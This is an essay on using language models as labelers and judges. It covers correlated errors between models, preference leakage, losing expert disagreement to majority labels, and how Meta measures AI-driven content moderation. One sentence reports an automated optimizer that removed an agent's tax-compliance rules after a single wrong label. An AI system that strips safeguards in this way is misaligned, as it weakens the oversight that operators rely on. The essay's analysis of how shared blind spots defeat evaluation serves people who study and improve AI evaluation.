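Clarke and Dietz warned about this circular arrangement, but it did not produce a near-perfect score here. Only 45.5% of the submitted documents counted as relevant. One reason may be that models differ a lot when given the same task. In the team's development tests, one small model graded 76% of documents 2 or higher, while GPT-5.5 graded 49% that high. Model scoring can also be too harsh. When the organizers checked the team's written answers for essential facts, human assessors found 46% of the facts and the automatic method found 8%.

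Some newer results favor automation. In *DoGMaTiQ*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had models write lists of questions a good report should answer, with acceptable answers taken from source documents. System rankings based on these lists had a tau of 0.73 with rankings based on human-written lists. Unlike the result that Clarke and Dietz criticized, this agreement held up within a subset of high-priority systems. Tau was lower, at 0.51, when people also matched the lists to the reports. Dietz is also a coauthor of *DoGMaTiQ*.

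Her remaining objection is about what happens after a judge passes such a test. In *LLM-Judge-as-a-System* (2026), Dietz describes a spiral that starts when researchers show that a model judge agrees with people about a set of existing systems, few of which contain such a judge. Developers then build model judges into their systems because this improves them. The old result no longer applies to the new systems, but people still cite it. She concludes that model judges need fresh human judgments of current systems in every round of evaluation. Developers can copy other safeguards, such as using several models or varying the prompt, into the systems under test, but they cannot build in the human assessors.

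### How often models make the same mistakes

A natural remedy is to take the labels from a different company's model. This helps only if different companies' models make different mistakes.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues compared how 71 models answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that both guessed wrong would pick the same option a third of the time. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same option 60% of the time. In a second collection, with 349 models and usually more options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from guessing. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

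*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports the same pattern in more recent models acting as judges. The judges picked the better of two responses, which makes this a yes/no task. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each agreed with the reference labels on 91% to 93% of 400 pairs. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56, where 0 means the errors were unrelated and 1 means they fell on exactly the same pairs. By a standard formula, the three judges together provided about as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges.

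Taken at face value, these figures imply a serious distortion. If two judges are each 92% accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on about 4.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% if their errors were independent. If one judge supplies the labels, the other scores about 93.5%, which is higher than the 92% a perfect system would score.

But some of the overlap may come from mistakes in the reference labels. When a label is wrong, every accurate judge disagrees with it, so the judges appear to share an error. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong and each judge independently makes a mistake on 5% of the pairs. The correlation between their apparent errors would be about 0.33, even though their real mistakes are uncorrelated. When Hossain and colleagues flipped up to 10% of the labels at random, the correlation barely changed. However, they used small open models, which make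 many more errors of their own, so a few wrong labels affect the correlation less.

This uncertainty is greater for judgment calls. On a second dataset, about preferences between responses where safety was at issue, the same three models agreed with the reference labels only 71% of the time, and their errors correlated at 0.60. The models may share a misunderstanding, or they may be applying a defensible standard that differs from the labelers'. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports a similar puzzle with a cheaper, faster kind of judge. These judges and language models agreed with each other more than with the human raters. Possible causes included overly literal reading, unstated conventions and disagreement among the raters, but the data could not distinguish between them.

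Combining different kinds of models reduces the overlap in their errors. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between a leading model and a small open one. But a vote among six leading and five small models was right 91.5% of the time, slightly below the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. On the safety dataset, where the small models were nearly as accurate as the leading ones, the mixed group's vote was the most accurate, at 71.3%.

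### Judges without a human answer key

A model that grades answers without a human-written key has to work out the right answer itself. If it gets a question wrong, it will mark the correct answer wrong and accept a wrong answer that matches its own.

Kim, Garg and colleagues tested this by scoring models against another model's answers. Whichever model supplied the answers, the scores overstated the accuracy of weaker models and understated the accuracy of stronger ones. The overstatement was often largest for models from the same company as the one that supplied the answers. A company that used such scores to decide whether to upgrade would therefore underestimate the improvement and might keep the older model.

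The essay *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?* warns that this failure is easy to miss, because a judge that shares a system's blind spots produces high scores that seem to show the system works well. It recommends that human experts decide what facts a good answer must contain, and that the model only check whether they are there. This gives the judge information it could not have generated from its own knowledge. The approach works less well for the harassment rule, where the hard part is the judgment itself, which an expert can't reduce to a list of facts.

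A judge can also favor models trained on its output. The 2025 paper *Preference Leakage* studies cases where one model produces training data for a "student" model, which is then graded by the first model, an earlier or later version of it, or another model from the same family. In experiments with several models and benchmarks, judges were biased toward their related students. The paper concludes that this bias is harder to detect than other known biases in model judges. The student may have a different name and come from a different company, so an evaluator would need to know where its training data came from to spot the connection.

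This could easily happen on the social network. OpenAI suggested training a small, cheap classifier on GPT-4's labels. If the company later uses more GPT-4 labels to test that classifier against a competitor's, the one trained on GPT-4's labels will have an advantage unrelated to how well it enforces the rule.

### Do wrong labels affect every system equally?

Builders of benchmarks sometimes reply that they only need to know which system is best, and that wrong labels lower every system's score equally. *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark* (Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about a collection of 57,750 engineering questions with reference answers written by GPT-5 Mini. Three other models graded seven systems' answers against these references on more than 5,000 of the questions, using a scale from 1 to 5. GPT-5 had the highest average, 4.48, followed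 by Claude Sonnet 4 with 4.31. A small Llama model had the lowest, 2.96.

The argument is correct if the labels' errors are independent of the tested system's errors. With yes/no labels that are 90% right, every extra percentage point of true accuracy adds 0.8 points to the measured score, so the better system still scores higher. Someone who has measured the labels' error rates on a human-labeled sample can also estimate the system's true accuracy.

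When systems share errors with the labels, the argument holds only for large differences in accuracy. By the general formula, a worse system scores higher than a better one when its additional overlap with the labels' mistakes is more than half the difference between the two systems' error rates. If 10% of labels are wrong, the overlap cannot exceed 10 percentage points, so the ranking of two systems can be reversed only if their true accuracies differ by less than 20 points. This fits the search results, where the model's grades separated good systems from bad ones but were less reliable among the best.

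The engineering scores are on a different scale, but the same reasoning suggests that GPT-5 really is better than the small Llama model. Its lead over Claude Sonnet 4 is less certain. Naser and colleagues state that the model that wrote the references, the systems under test and the judges share no training pipeline. But OpenAI made GPT-5 Mini, which wrote the references, as well as GPT-5 and one of the three judges. GPT-5 may well be the best system tested, but this test can't rule out that its lead came from resembling the model that wrote the answers.

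Naser and colleagues also looked for bad reference answers by finding questions where the strongest systems scored 3 or lower. Only 1.7% of the questions met this condition, and they treat that figure as an upper limit on how many references contain invented material. But the check finds a bad reference only if the strong systems' answers differ from it. If those systems make the same mistake as GPT-5 Mini, they score well and the question isn't flagged. A real upper limit would require engineers to check a random sample of the references, which Naser and colleagues say they intend to arrange.

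Wrong labels can also affect some classifiers' scores more than others, even when no classifier shares a blind spot with the model that supplied the labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) points out that results can become biased or unstable if the judge is more accurate on some parts of a test than on others. For example, if the labels are accurate for plain insults but poor for sarcasm, a classifier that is unusually good at recognizing sarcasm gets little credit for it.

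### When the model is more accurate than the reviewers

A better defense of model labels is that human reviewers are often less accurate. Soboroff quotes researchers at Microsoft who found that model labels for Bing were "more accurate than any third-party labeler, including staff". If that is true, it seems unreasonable to use the reviewers' labels as the reference.

For many purposes it is. If the company needs labels so that it can act on them, it should prefer the more accurate source. Soboroff allows that model labels may also be useful as noisy training data. To compare systems, though, the independence of the errors can matter more than their number. Suppose reviewers are right 80% of the time and a model is right 92% of the time, and the company is choosing between two classifiers. One is 92% accurate and shares errors with the labeling model to the degree that Hossain and colleagues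 measured. The other is 97% accurate, and its errors are independent of everyone else's:

| Classifier | True accuracy | Score against reviewers' labels | Score against the model's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Related to the labeling model | 92% | 75% | 94% |
| Unrelated | 97% | 78% | 89% |

Scores measured against the reviewers' labels are far too low, but they rank the two classifiers correctly. Using the model's labels instead makes the scores more plausible but reverses the ranking.

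This example assumes that the reviewers' mistakes are independent of both classifiers' mistakes. But a post that misleads reviewers may also mislead a classifier. Reviewers who have seen a model's suggestions are also likely to share some of its mistakes, since the workers in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment mostly took GPT-4's suggestions. Using the reviewers' labels also shrinks a true difference of five points to a measured difference of three, so the company needs more labeled posts to be confident that the difference is real.

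The model would be the better reference if the company were testing something whose mistakes are unrelated to the model's, as might be true of new human reviewers who work without AI help. Soboroff also makes an exception for a model that has information the tested systems lack, such as human judgments on the same test queries.

The company would also have to know that the model is more accurate. As in Gilardi and colleagues' pilot, agreement with the reviewers' labels can't show this. The company would need a better standard for at least a sample of cases, such as an expert panel's labels or what the person who typed the query wanted. It could then use that sample to test the classifiers directly.

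### Training new models on the labels

Once model labels are in the database, engineers will use them to train the next classifier as well as to test it. A classifier that learned to reproduce the labels perfectly would score 100% on the test but be right only 90% of the time. A classifier that learned from careful experts and was right 95% of the time would score 86%, if its errors were independent of the errors in the model labels. The company would then choose the less accurate classifier because it scored higher.

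If the labeling model makes occasional random mistakes, a new classifier can learn the general pattern despite them and may end up more accurate than its labels. But it will learn consistent mistakes, because they are part of the pattern. A classifier trained on labels that treat every slur as an attack will learn to flag people who quote abuse they received.

Errors can build up if each model labels the training data for the next. Suppose the first labels are 90% correct, and each model reproduces 98% of the labels it learned from and flips the other 2% at random, whether or not they were correct. After five generations, accuracy has fallen to about 83%, but each model still scored 98% against the labels it learned from. The test compares each model only with the previous generation's labels, so it doesn't measure the total decline.

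This calculation shows what could happen, and real systems may do better. Re-sorting search results by a model's grades improved them according to human assessors, so training on such grades may also help, at least until the new system is about as good as the labeling model. Dietz and colleagues warn of a "self-training collapse" in which search systems learn from model judgments and their output then trains the next judge, so that small biases grow. They base this warning on research about models trained on generated text, and report no experiment of their own on repeated training with relevance labels. Whether systems decline, and how fast, would probably depend on how much human-labeled data each generation still receives.

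They suggest detecting it by testing every generation on a fixed set of human-labeled cases that are never used for training. In the example above, accuracy on these cases would fall by about 1.5 percentage points per generation. An automated optimizer that targets the model's labels can do damage much sooner. Wahi found that one removed an agent's tax-compliance rules because of a single wrong label.

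## What is lost when one label replaces disagreeing experts

Test scores are calculated as if each case had one right answer. When a case is a judgment call, how experts split on it is useful information. An organization that stores only one label per case loses this information, whether the label came from a majority vote or a language model.

### Two posts with the same label

Suppose five experienced reviewers at the social network read two posts. All five call the first one harassment, but only three say the same of the second. A majority vote gives both posts the same label.

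To see how different the two labels are, assume for the moment that each post does have a right answer, that harassing and harmless posts are equally common, and that each reviewer is right 80% of the time, independently of the others. After a 3–2 vote,

chance that the majority is wrong = (0.2³ × 0.8²) / (0.2³ × 0.8² + 0.8³ × 0.2²) = 20%

The same calculation for a 5–0 vote gives about 0.1%:

| Post | Majority label | Stored distribution | Chance that the majority is wrong |
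|---|---|---|---|
| First | Harassment | 5/0 | 0.1% |
| Second | Harassment | 3/2 | 20% |

Under these assumptions, reviewers would split 3–2 on about a quarter of all posts, and those posts would account for almost nine in ten of the wrong majority labels. Anyone with the vote distributions could therefore find most of the errors by checking the 3–2 posts. Real reviewers make some of the same mistakes, so a unanimous panel is wrong more often than 0.1% of the time, but a split would still indicate that the majority label is more likely to be wrong.

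The second post may instead have no single right answer. If 60% of all qualified reviewers would call it harassment, another panel of five would reach the opposite verdict 32% of the time. So when a new reviewer loses a point for disagreeing with the stored label, the reason may be who happened to be on the original panel.

### Why experts disagree

Some disagreements are slips, such as when a reviewer skips a line or clicks the wrong button. Frequent slips suggest that reviewers are tired or that the labeling screen is confusing, but they contain no information about the post, so a single label should remove them. The statistical model that Chew and colleagues propose suggests that slips can be recognized by showing the same person the same case again, since people usually don't repeat a slip but do repeat a settled opinion.

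Other disagreements arise because someone lacks information. *Artificial Authority* (Genovese, Hegstrom et al., 2026), a review of model judges in healthcare, describes a system that checked statements in hospital summaries against patients' electronic records. It often marked clinicians' statements as unsupported because they included details missing from the records. A vote between the clinician and the system would not have supplied those details. The useful response is to find the missing information and relabel the case, after which one label may be enough.

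An ambiguous rule can also divide people who have read the same text carefully. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, looked for such ambiguities in 350 chatbot conversations that 123 people had each rated as safe or unsafe. For each rater, they fitted a short set of rules that predicted their ratings from a conversation's content. They compared these rules with ones fitted to safety experts' labels.

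Some raters misunderstood the instructions and marked a conversation unsafe whenever the user said something harmful, although their task was to judge only the chatbot's reply. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing or correcting the user. The experts' labels treated this as safe, but the policy did not say whether changing the subject was good enough. A majority vote would give each conversation a label but leave the gap in the policy. A single label makes sense only after someone rewrites the rule.

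The hardest disagreements come from different values or specialist knowledge. In one conversation, a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, which could pass for medical advice. Raters with a college education labeled it unsafe, and those with a high school education or less labeled it safe. The raters were not experts, and Oesterling and colleagues do not claim that education caused the difference. They also admit that disagreement over an unclear rule is often hard to tell apart from a conflict of values, because whoever clarifies the rule has to decide whose values it follows.

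The minority on a panel may be better informed because it has specialist knowledge. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026), a paper on slurs that the targeted communities have reclaimed, cites a finding that amateurs label more text as hate speech than experts do, even when both have had training. If two of the five reviewers know how a community uses a word and are outvoted by the three who don't, the majority label discards the most useful answers. But a platform can't simply defer to any one member of the community, because members disagree with each other too.

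A single label should not remove disagreements of this kind. The organization still has to decide what to do with the post, but the record should show that it chose between defensible views. Adding reviewers won't resolve the disagreement. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) cites research on whether one sentence follows from another, in which disagreement persisted as the researchers collected more ratings.

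On judgment calls, an organization can seldom find out how often the minority is right. When the dispute is about a fact, a lone dissenting answer sometimes turns out to be correct. In one project that Genovese and colleagues review, the dissent worth keeping came from a model judge, which caught errors that human reviewers had missed, such as the inclusion of drugs that are not for asthma.

### One model, asked many times

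A team could try to recover the lost information by asking the model the same question repeatedly and storing the spread of its answers. The answers do vary, and *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) measured this inconsistency in model judges across several tasks. But there is no obvious reason why this spread should match the disagreement among experts. A model's answers vary because the software picks each word partly at random, while experts differ in what they know, what they value and how they read the rule.

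*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models are uncertain where people disagree about emotion. The study used 2,000 Reddit comments that three to five people had each labeled with one or more of 28 categories, such as gratitude or annoyance. Four language models labeled every comment 40 times, at four levels of randomness. The researchers then calculated how spread out the answers to each comment were, for the people and for each model. If a model were uncertain about the same comments that divided people, the two measures would rise together.

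They did so only weakly, with correlations between 0.20 and 0.24 for the four models. A few raters per comment give only a rough measure of disagreement, so no method could have come close to 1. But a much smaller model trained on people's labels for this task reached 0.47, so the language models missed a good deal of predictable disagreement.

All four models were small or inexpensive. Stronger ones might do better, but the evidence on size is mixed. *The Ghost Annotator* (2026), a study of content moderation, reports that larger models were more confident than smaller ones and differed more from human labels, although every model tested was less certain when people disagreed.

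A team could also ask the model directly how many people would choose each label. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared this with sampling the model's answer 10 times, on five datasets about hate speech, emotions and the helpfulness of chatbot answers, using models of several sizes, with and without worked examples. Asking directly predicted human disagreement better than the spread of the sampled answers in 95% of 120 comparisons, but it predicted the majority label better only 28% of the time. A team that picks the method that best predicts majority labels may therefore pick the one that is worse at finding disputed cases.

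Ni and colleagues also compared ordinary models with reasoning models, which companies train heavily on mathematics and programming problems that have one checkable answer. On cases that closely divided people, the reasoning models came closer than the ordinary models to the actual split in only 18% of 50 comparisons. To find out why, they read 40 cases. In 85% of them, the reasoning model's output treated the guidelines as if everyone would apply them the same way, while the ordinary model's output took into account that people have different backgrounds. These models date from early 2025, and later ones may behave differently.

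A small model trained on human labels predicted disagreement better than the best language model on hate speech, but worse on helpfulness. The correlation between predicted and actual disagreement was 0.55 for the small model and 0.46 for the language model on hate speech, and 0.02 and 0.23 on helpfulness. Some disagreements are apparently hard to predict even from thousands of examples.

A model's stated confidence in a label doesn't show how many experts would agree with it. If 60% of experts would call a post harassment, a model could correctly be 100% confident that most experts would. Someone who mistook that 100% for the share of experts who agree would not learn that 40% disagree.

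### Several models as a panel

Asking several different models works better, and the best evidence for this also challenges the idea that human labels deserve priority. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) took yes/no labeling tasks from 14 published political science studies, such as whether a text contains negative campaigning. For each task, 13 language models and the three researchers, all doctoral students, labeled the same 100 texts under the same written rules. The researchers did not discuss hard cases.

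Except for the oldest model, the models agreed with the people about as well as the people agreed with each other. The models also disagreed with each other mostly on texts that divided the people. Nakamura and colleagues measured this with a score that runs from 0, when all 13 models agree, to 0.5, when they are evenly divided:

disagreement = 2 × (share answering yes) × (share answering no)

On the seven tasks with higher human agreement, the average was 0.075 when the three people all agreed and 0.250 when they split. On the other seven tasks, the averages were similar, at 0.085 and 0.239.

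A score of 0.250 is about what 13 models produce when 11 answer one way and 2 the other, while a 2–1 split among three people scores 0.44. The models' disagreement was a useful sign that a text was difficult, but it made the text look less disputed than the three people's answers did. Part of the gap may be due to chance, since one person's mistake is enough to split a panel of three.

The approach misses errors that leading models share, and they share many. If all of them label a quoted slur as an attack, they agree perfectly and nobody looks at the post. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites other recent work finding that the spread of models' labels matches human disagreement only partially, and in ways that differ from model to model. Nakamura and colleagues also say that their comparison does not show how models would measure up against trained expert coders.

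### Testing a judge when two answers are defensible

Most labeling forms require one answer even if the reviewer thinks two are reasonable. This affects the human labels teams use to decide whether a model judge is good enough.

Suppose 40 of 100 posts are borderline, meaning a careful reviewer would accept either label. The human reviewers leave doubtful posts up, so they mark all 40 "no violation". Judge A also classifies these 40 posts as borderline, but marks them "violation" when it can give only one label. Judge B classifies all 40 as plainly harmless. Everyone agrees on the other 60 posts. Judge A's single labels match the reviewers' 60% of the time, and Judge B's match 100% of the time. If the reviewers and judges could give both labels to posts they considered borderline, Judge A would match the reviewers on all 100 posts and Judge B on only 60.

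*Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compared ways of choosing a judge model, using 11 real rating tasks and nine commercial models. Judges chosen for their agreement with raters who had to pick a single answer performed up to 31% worse than judges chosen using ratings from people who could mark every reasonable answer. On some tasks, the choice of method may make little difference.

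The lost information is hard to recover later. An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), proves that even if raters never make mistakes, the single answers they are forced to choose don't reveal which others they would have accepted, unless the form includes an option such as "maybe". The researchers had this problem with a public collection of online comments that combined "not toxic" and "hard to say" into one category. They had to guess what share of the raters in that category would also have accepted "toxic". At 20% or less, Claude Sonnet 3.5 made the decisions most consistent with the raters' views, but at 30%, Mistral Small did.

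Disagreement can also make a judge look better than it is. Chehbouni and colleagues cite research showing that a judge's correlation with human labels can be artificially high when people are very unsure of their own labels.

Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which three experts rated each of 1,080 answers to patients' health questions on eight qualities. The researchers treated the median rating as correct and scored five model judges against it. The judges matched it 99% of the time on grammar and 98% on whether an answer fit the scientific consensus, but only 68% on whether anything was missing and 49% on empathy. The low agreement on empathy could mean that the judges misread the answers, or that the experts were divided and taking the median hid their disagreement. All three experts chose the same rating only about two-thirds of the time.

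### The case for one answer

Some disagreement comes from faults in the labeling process, and removing it is an improvement. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for one of their tasks to say more precisely what counted and how to handle mixed cases. Agreement among the three human labelers rose from 0.27 to 0.64 on a measure that, like kappa, corrects for chance. The labelers had written the new rules and had already seen the texts, which may have raised their agreement. But most of the newer models also agreed with them more under the new rules, and the models had no memory of the first round. Much of the original disagreement apparently came from poorly worded rules.

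A minority opinion can also be mistaken. In the example of five reviewers who are each right 80% of the time, the two dissenters in a 3–2 split are wrong four times out of five.

The strongest argument for a single answer is fairness to the people whose cases are decided. If 40% of reviewers would remove a certain post and each post goes to one reviewer, two users who write the same thing get different outcomes 48% of the time. Similarly, a patient's place in the queue should not depend on which nurse is on duty. A model that gives the same answer for identical cases removes this element of chance, and organizations are right to value that.

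Equal treatment is not enough if the rule is applied badly. A model that flags every slur treats identical posts identically, but people who quote abuse always have their posts taken down. If many reviewers judged those posts instead, some would stay up, and the inconsistency might alert someone to the problem.

An organization can also make consistent decisions while keeping a record of expert disagreement. It can remove every post that at least three of five reviewers would remove, and still record when the vote was three to two. The argument from fairness supports making a single decision for each kind of case, but not storing only that decision.

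### Keeping the disagreement on record

The simplest method is to store the distribution of answers and score systems against it. *What Majority Labels Hide* reports that a series of research competitions on learning from disagreement does this by adding up the differences between the predicted and actual shares. For the post with the 3/2 split, a classifier that predicts 60% harassment and 40% no violation has an error of 0. One that predicts 100% harassment has an error of 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, although it would get a perfect score against the majority label.

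Five answers give only a rough picture of what the profession thinks. If one in five qualified reviewers would dissent, a panel of five will still be unanimous about a third of the time. A distribution of answers also doesn't show who dissented or why. Two dissenters may have been tired, or they may have been the only reviewers who understood the slang. To find out, the organization has to keep each person's answer and, ideally, a short reason for it.

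When individual annotators' answers are available, a model can learn from them separately. In 2022, Gordon and colleagues proposed jury learning, in which a model predicts how each annotator would label a new post. The platform then chooses the makeup of a simulated jury, such as how many members belong to the group a post targets, and uses the jury's predicted verdict. The platform must therefore state openly whose judgment counts, whereas in a majority vote that depends on who happened to label the post. But the jurors' votes are predicted from past answers, so they can't show how people would react to a kind of abuse that didn't exist when they labeled the data.

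Stutz and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating AI Systems under Uncertain Ground Truth*, tested classifiers that identify skin conditions from photographs. For each case, several dermatologists had listed possible diagnoses in order of likelihood. Evaluators usually merge such lists into one correct diagnosis. Stutz and colleagues instead used a statistical model to generate many plausible versions of the correct answer and scored the classifiers against all of them, so the scores reflected the experts' disagreement. The right diagnosis was quite uncertain for a large share of the cases, and the usual method had overstated the classifiers' performance.

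A published figure can show disagreement as a range. Nakamura and colleagues suggest counting every ambiguous text first as a no and then as a yes. If 20 of 100 posts are clearly harassment, 70 clearly aren't and 10 are open to dispute, the published figure would be 20% to 30%. Someone still has to decide which posts are ambiguous, and if many are, the range may be too wide to be useful.

### Experts who no longer decide first

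All these methods depend on people who can still judge a case well on their own. Experts get less practice if a model decides first and they only approve its answers. A 2025 study of colonoscopy in Poland gives some evidence that this can weaken a skill. Budzyń and colleagues looked at four centers that had introduced an AI tool for spotting adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In examinations without the tool, doctors found at least one adenoma 28.4% of the time before its introduction and 22.4% of the time afterward.

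The doctors were experienced, so the drop was not due to beginners who had never learned to work without help. But the study was observational, and something else may have changed between the two periods it compared, such as the doctors' workload or the mix of patients. It also covered only the first few months, too short to show whether the effect lasts or whether regular practice without the tool would reverse it.

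Colonoscopy also differs from labeling. A doctor's skill lies partly in knowing where to look, and the tool helps with this by highlighting suspicious spots, while a reviewer has the whole text on the screen. If reviewers do lose skill in the same way, they will make more mistakes when they label cases independently, and it will be harder to tell whether a 3/2 split is due to a difficult case or a panel that is out of practice.

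## Content moderation: similar models enforce the rules and measure the result

Social networks make millions of judgment calls about posts, and the largest ones publish figures on how well they make them. These figures depend on reference labels, which people used to supply. Language models now decide which posts to remove, and they are also beginning to label the samples used to measure how well the removals work. Pinterest already measures its moderation this way, and Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, announced in March 2026 that AI would help with its measurements.

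### Two figures and the samples behind them

The first figure is prevalence, the share of all content views that went to rule-breaking posts. Facebook (2019) explained that it counts views because content does harm when people see it, and one post may go viral while another stays online unseen. If 5 of every 10,000 views go to posts that break the nudity rule, the prevalence of nudity is 0.05%. The company can't check every view, so it labels the posts in a sample and uses the result to estimate prevalence across the platform.

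The second figure is precision, here the share of removed posts that broke a rule. Meta's *Precision* (2025) describes the same procedure for this figure, except that the sample comes from content the company has acted against. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) describes how the company estimates the number of posts it removes by mistake. The company combines precision with the number of removals in each policy area and adds up the results, so any labeling error in the precision figure carries over to this estimate.

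Posts that the company wrongly left up can appear only in the prevalence sample, while posts it wrongly removed can appear only in the precision sample.

A single precision figure for a whole platform also mostly reflects the most common kinds of removal. Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 23.8 million removals of ordinary user content in the European Union in the first half of 2025. Spam accounted for 46% of them, and bullying and harassment for 6%. If half of the bullying and harassment removals had been wrong, overall precision would have been less than three percentage points lower than if they had all been right.

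### When enforcement and measurement share a blind spot

Suppose users of the social network write 100,000 posts a day, and each post would get the same number of views. Of the 1,000 posts that break the harassment rule, 800 are open insults and 200 use coded language that the enforcement model doesn't detect. The model removes the open insults before anyone sees them. It also removes 100 harmless posts in which people quote abuse they received.

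Of the 900 removals, 800 were right, so precision is 89%. Of the 99,100 posts that remain, 200 break the rule, so prevalence is 0.20%. Careful human labelers would find roughly these figures. A second model that labels the samples may not:

| Who labels the samples | Measured prevalence | Measured precision |
|---|---|---|
| People who label every post correctly | 0.20% | 89% |
| A model that shares half of the enforcement model's mistakes | 0.10% | 94% |
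| A model that shares all of them | 0% | 100% |

The coded insults are missing from the statistics because neither model recognizes them, and the wrongful removals are missing because both models make the same mistake about quoted abuse. This can happen even if the company uses different models for the two jobs. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that models from the same developer often give the same wrong answers, as do accurate models from different developers.

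When similar models enforce the rules and measure the result, the figures can still show a real improvement, but they exaggerate it. If 200 open insults and 200 coded ones are getting past moderation, and a better enforcement model stops half of the open ones, the true number falls from 400 to 300, or by 25%. A labeling model that can't recognize the coded insults counts a fall from 200 to 100, or 50%.

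Model labels can make the company look worse. If tired human labelers miss many violations, switching to a model that catches more of them would raise measured prevalence, even if the model consistently missed a few kinds. Whether the switch raises or lowers measured prevalence depends on the errors that both the humans and the model make.

### Meta's figures before and after March 2026

In December 2025, Meta described precision as a measurement that people make. It acknowledged that the people who label samples sometimes make mistakes, so two people may review a sample, and a third decides if they disagree. This is a simple form of adjudication, although Meta's "may" leaves open how often it happens.

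The first global results appeared the same month in Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025). Precision was more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, which Meta described as about one mistaken removal in ten. Meta also said that over the next few years it would move to more advanced language models and need less human review.

Even when people did the labeling, a change in how they worked could shift the published figures substantially. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2024* (2024) attributes a rise in the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook to better training in how to label violations. Meta gave a similar explanation for most of the increases it reported in the third quarter of 2025. In the fourth quarter, the reported prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%, an increase of about half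 when measured between midpoints. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) attributes this apparent rise to changes in reviewer training and review workflows, which affect how people label the samples, so the amount of such content that users saw may not have changed.

In that March 2026 report, Meta also announced that AI would help it measure prevalence and that its next reports would reflect this. On the same day, Meta said in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that its experts would remain in charge of measuring performance. The two statements can both be true, since people can supervise a model that does the labeling.

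Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) covers the first half of the year. On Facebook, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta attributes the drop to language models it had deployed to close gaps in enforcement. Precision averaged around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram.

The fall in nudity, a little under 30% by the midpoints, is smaller than the rise on Instagram that came from changes in human labeling. If Meta changed its labeling method during the same period, that alone could have caused the fall, though the explanation given may well be right. The report's overview doesn't specify whether people, models or both labeled the samples, and the March announcement is only a statement of intent, so neither settles the matter.

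Whoever labeled the samples could still recognize many violations. The prevalence of violent and graphic content rose by about 0.05 percentage points on both platforms, which Meta attributes to real-world events. This rise is evidence that the labelers did not simply approve whatever the enforcement system left up. It is weaker evidence about content that is hard to recognize, such as coded harassment. Meta could separate a change in labeling from a change on the platform by having the old and new labelers label the same sample and publishing both results.

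### Fewer reviewers

The number of people who could supply independent labels is also falling. In March, Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would cut back on outside moderation companies. In June, the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of the review requests that used to go to people. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), a German outlet's account of that report, adds that Meta wanted AI to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year. The Financial Times's sources said Meta mainly wanted to save money for AI investments. Meta denied this and said it wanted to improve quality.

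Some employees thought the change was happening too fast. They told the Financial Times that the models blocked or hid harmless content and that the company didn't sufficiently measure how well the models performed, a claim Meta rejects. In November, more employees spoke to the Guardian. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Dupré, 2026) summarizes their complaints that the systems miss nuance, especially in languages other than English, and take down posts they shouldn't. Some teams had only half or two-thirds of their former staff, and users had more trouble getting mistakes fixed.

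These reports come from unnamed employees, some of whom may fear for their jobs, and they don't show how often the models are wrong. People inside a company hear much more about failures than about the millions of posts that cause no trouble. But employees who deal with users' problems may notice failures that don't show up in an average, such as poor performance in one language.

### Thirteen percent fewer mistakes, according to what?

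Meta answered both newspapers with the same figures. In its tests, the new systems made 13% fewer mistakes than humans on average and found 10% more violations.

Counting either side's mistakes requires knowing the right answers. Neither Meta's statement, as Dupré quotes it, nor heise online's account identifies the source of those answers. The quoted statement also omits how many posts Meta tested, in which languages and under which rules.

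The reference labels for the 13% figure may have come from Meta's "most experienced reviewers". In its description of its testing in March, the company says it compares a model's answers with those of these reviewers before the model makes real decisions. If they also supplied the reference labels, and did so without seeing the models' answers, the comparison would be a good one, because it would score ordinary reviewers and models against a group that is probably more accurate than either. But Meta has not connected this testing to the 13% figure, so this is a guess.

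The source of the labels matters because a small overlap in mistakes can produce a difference of this size. Suppose reviewers and models are each wrong on 10% of posts, and the reference labels are wrong on 5%. If the reviewers' mistakes are independent of the reference's, both are wrong on 0.5% of posts, and the reviewers appear to be wrong on 14%. If the models and the reference are both wrong on 1.5% of posts, the models appear to be wrong on only 12%. The models would appear to make 14% fewer mistakes than the reviewers, although the two are equally accurate.

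This could happen if a related model had supplied the labels, or if the experienced reviewers had seen the models' answers first. The opposite bias could arise if ordinary reviewers supplied the labels. The reference would then share more mistakes with the reviewers being tested, and the models might be better than Meta's figure implies.

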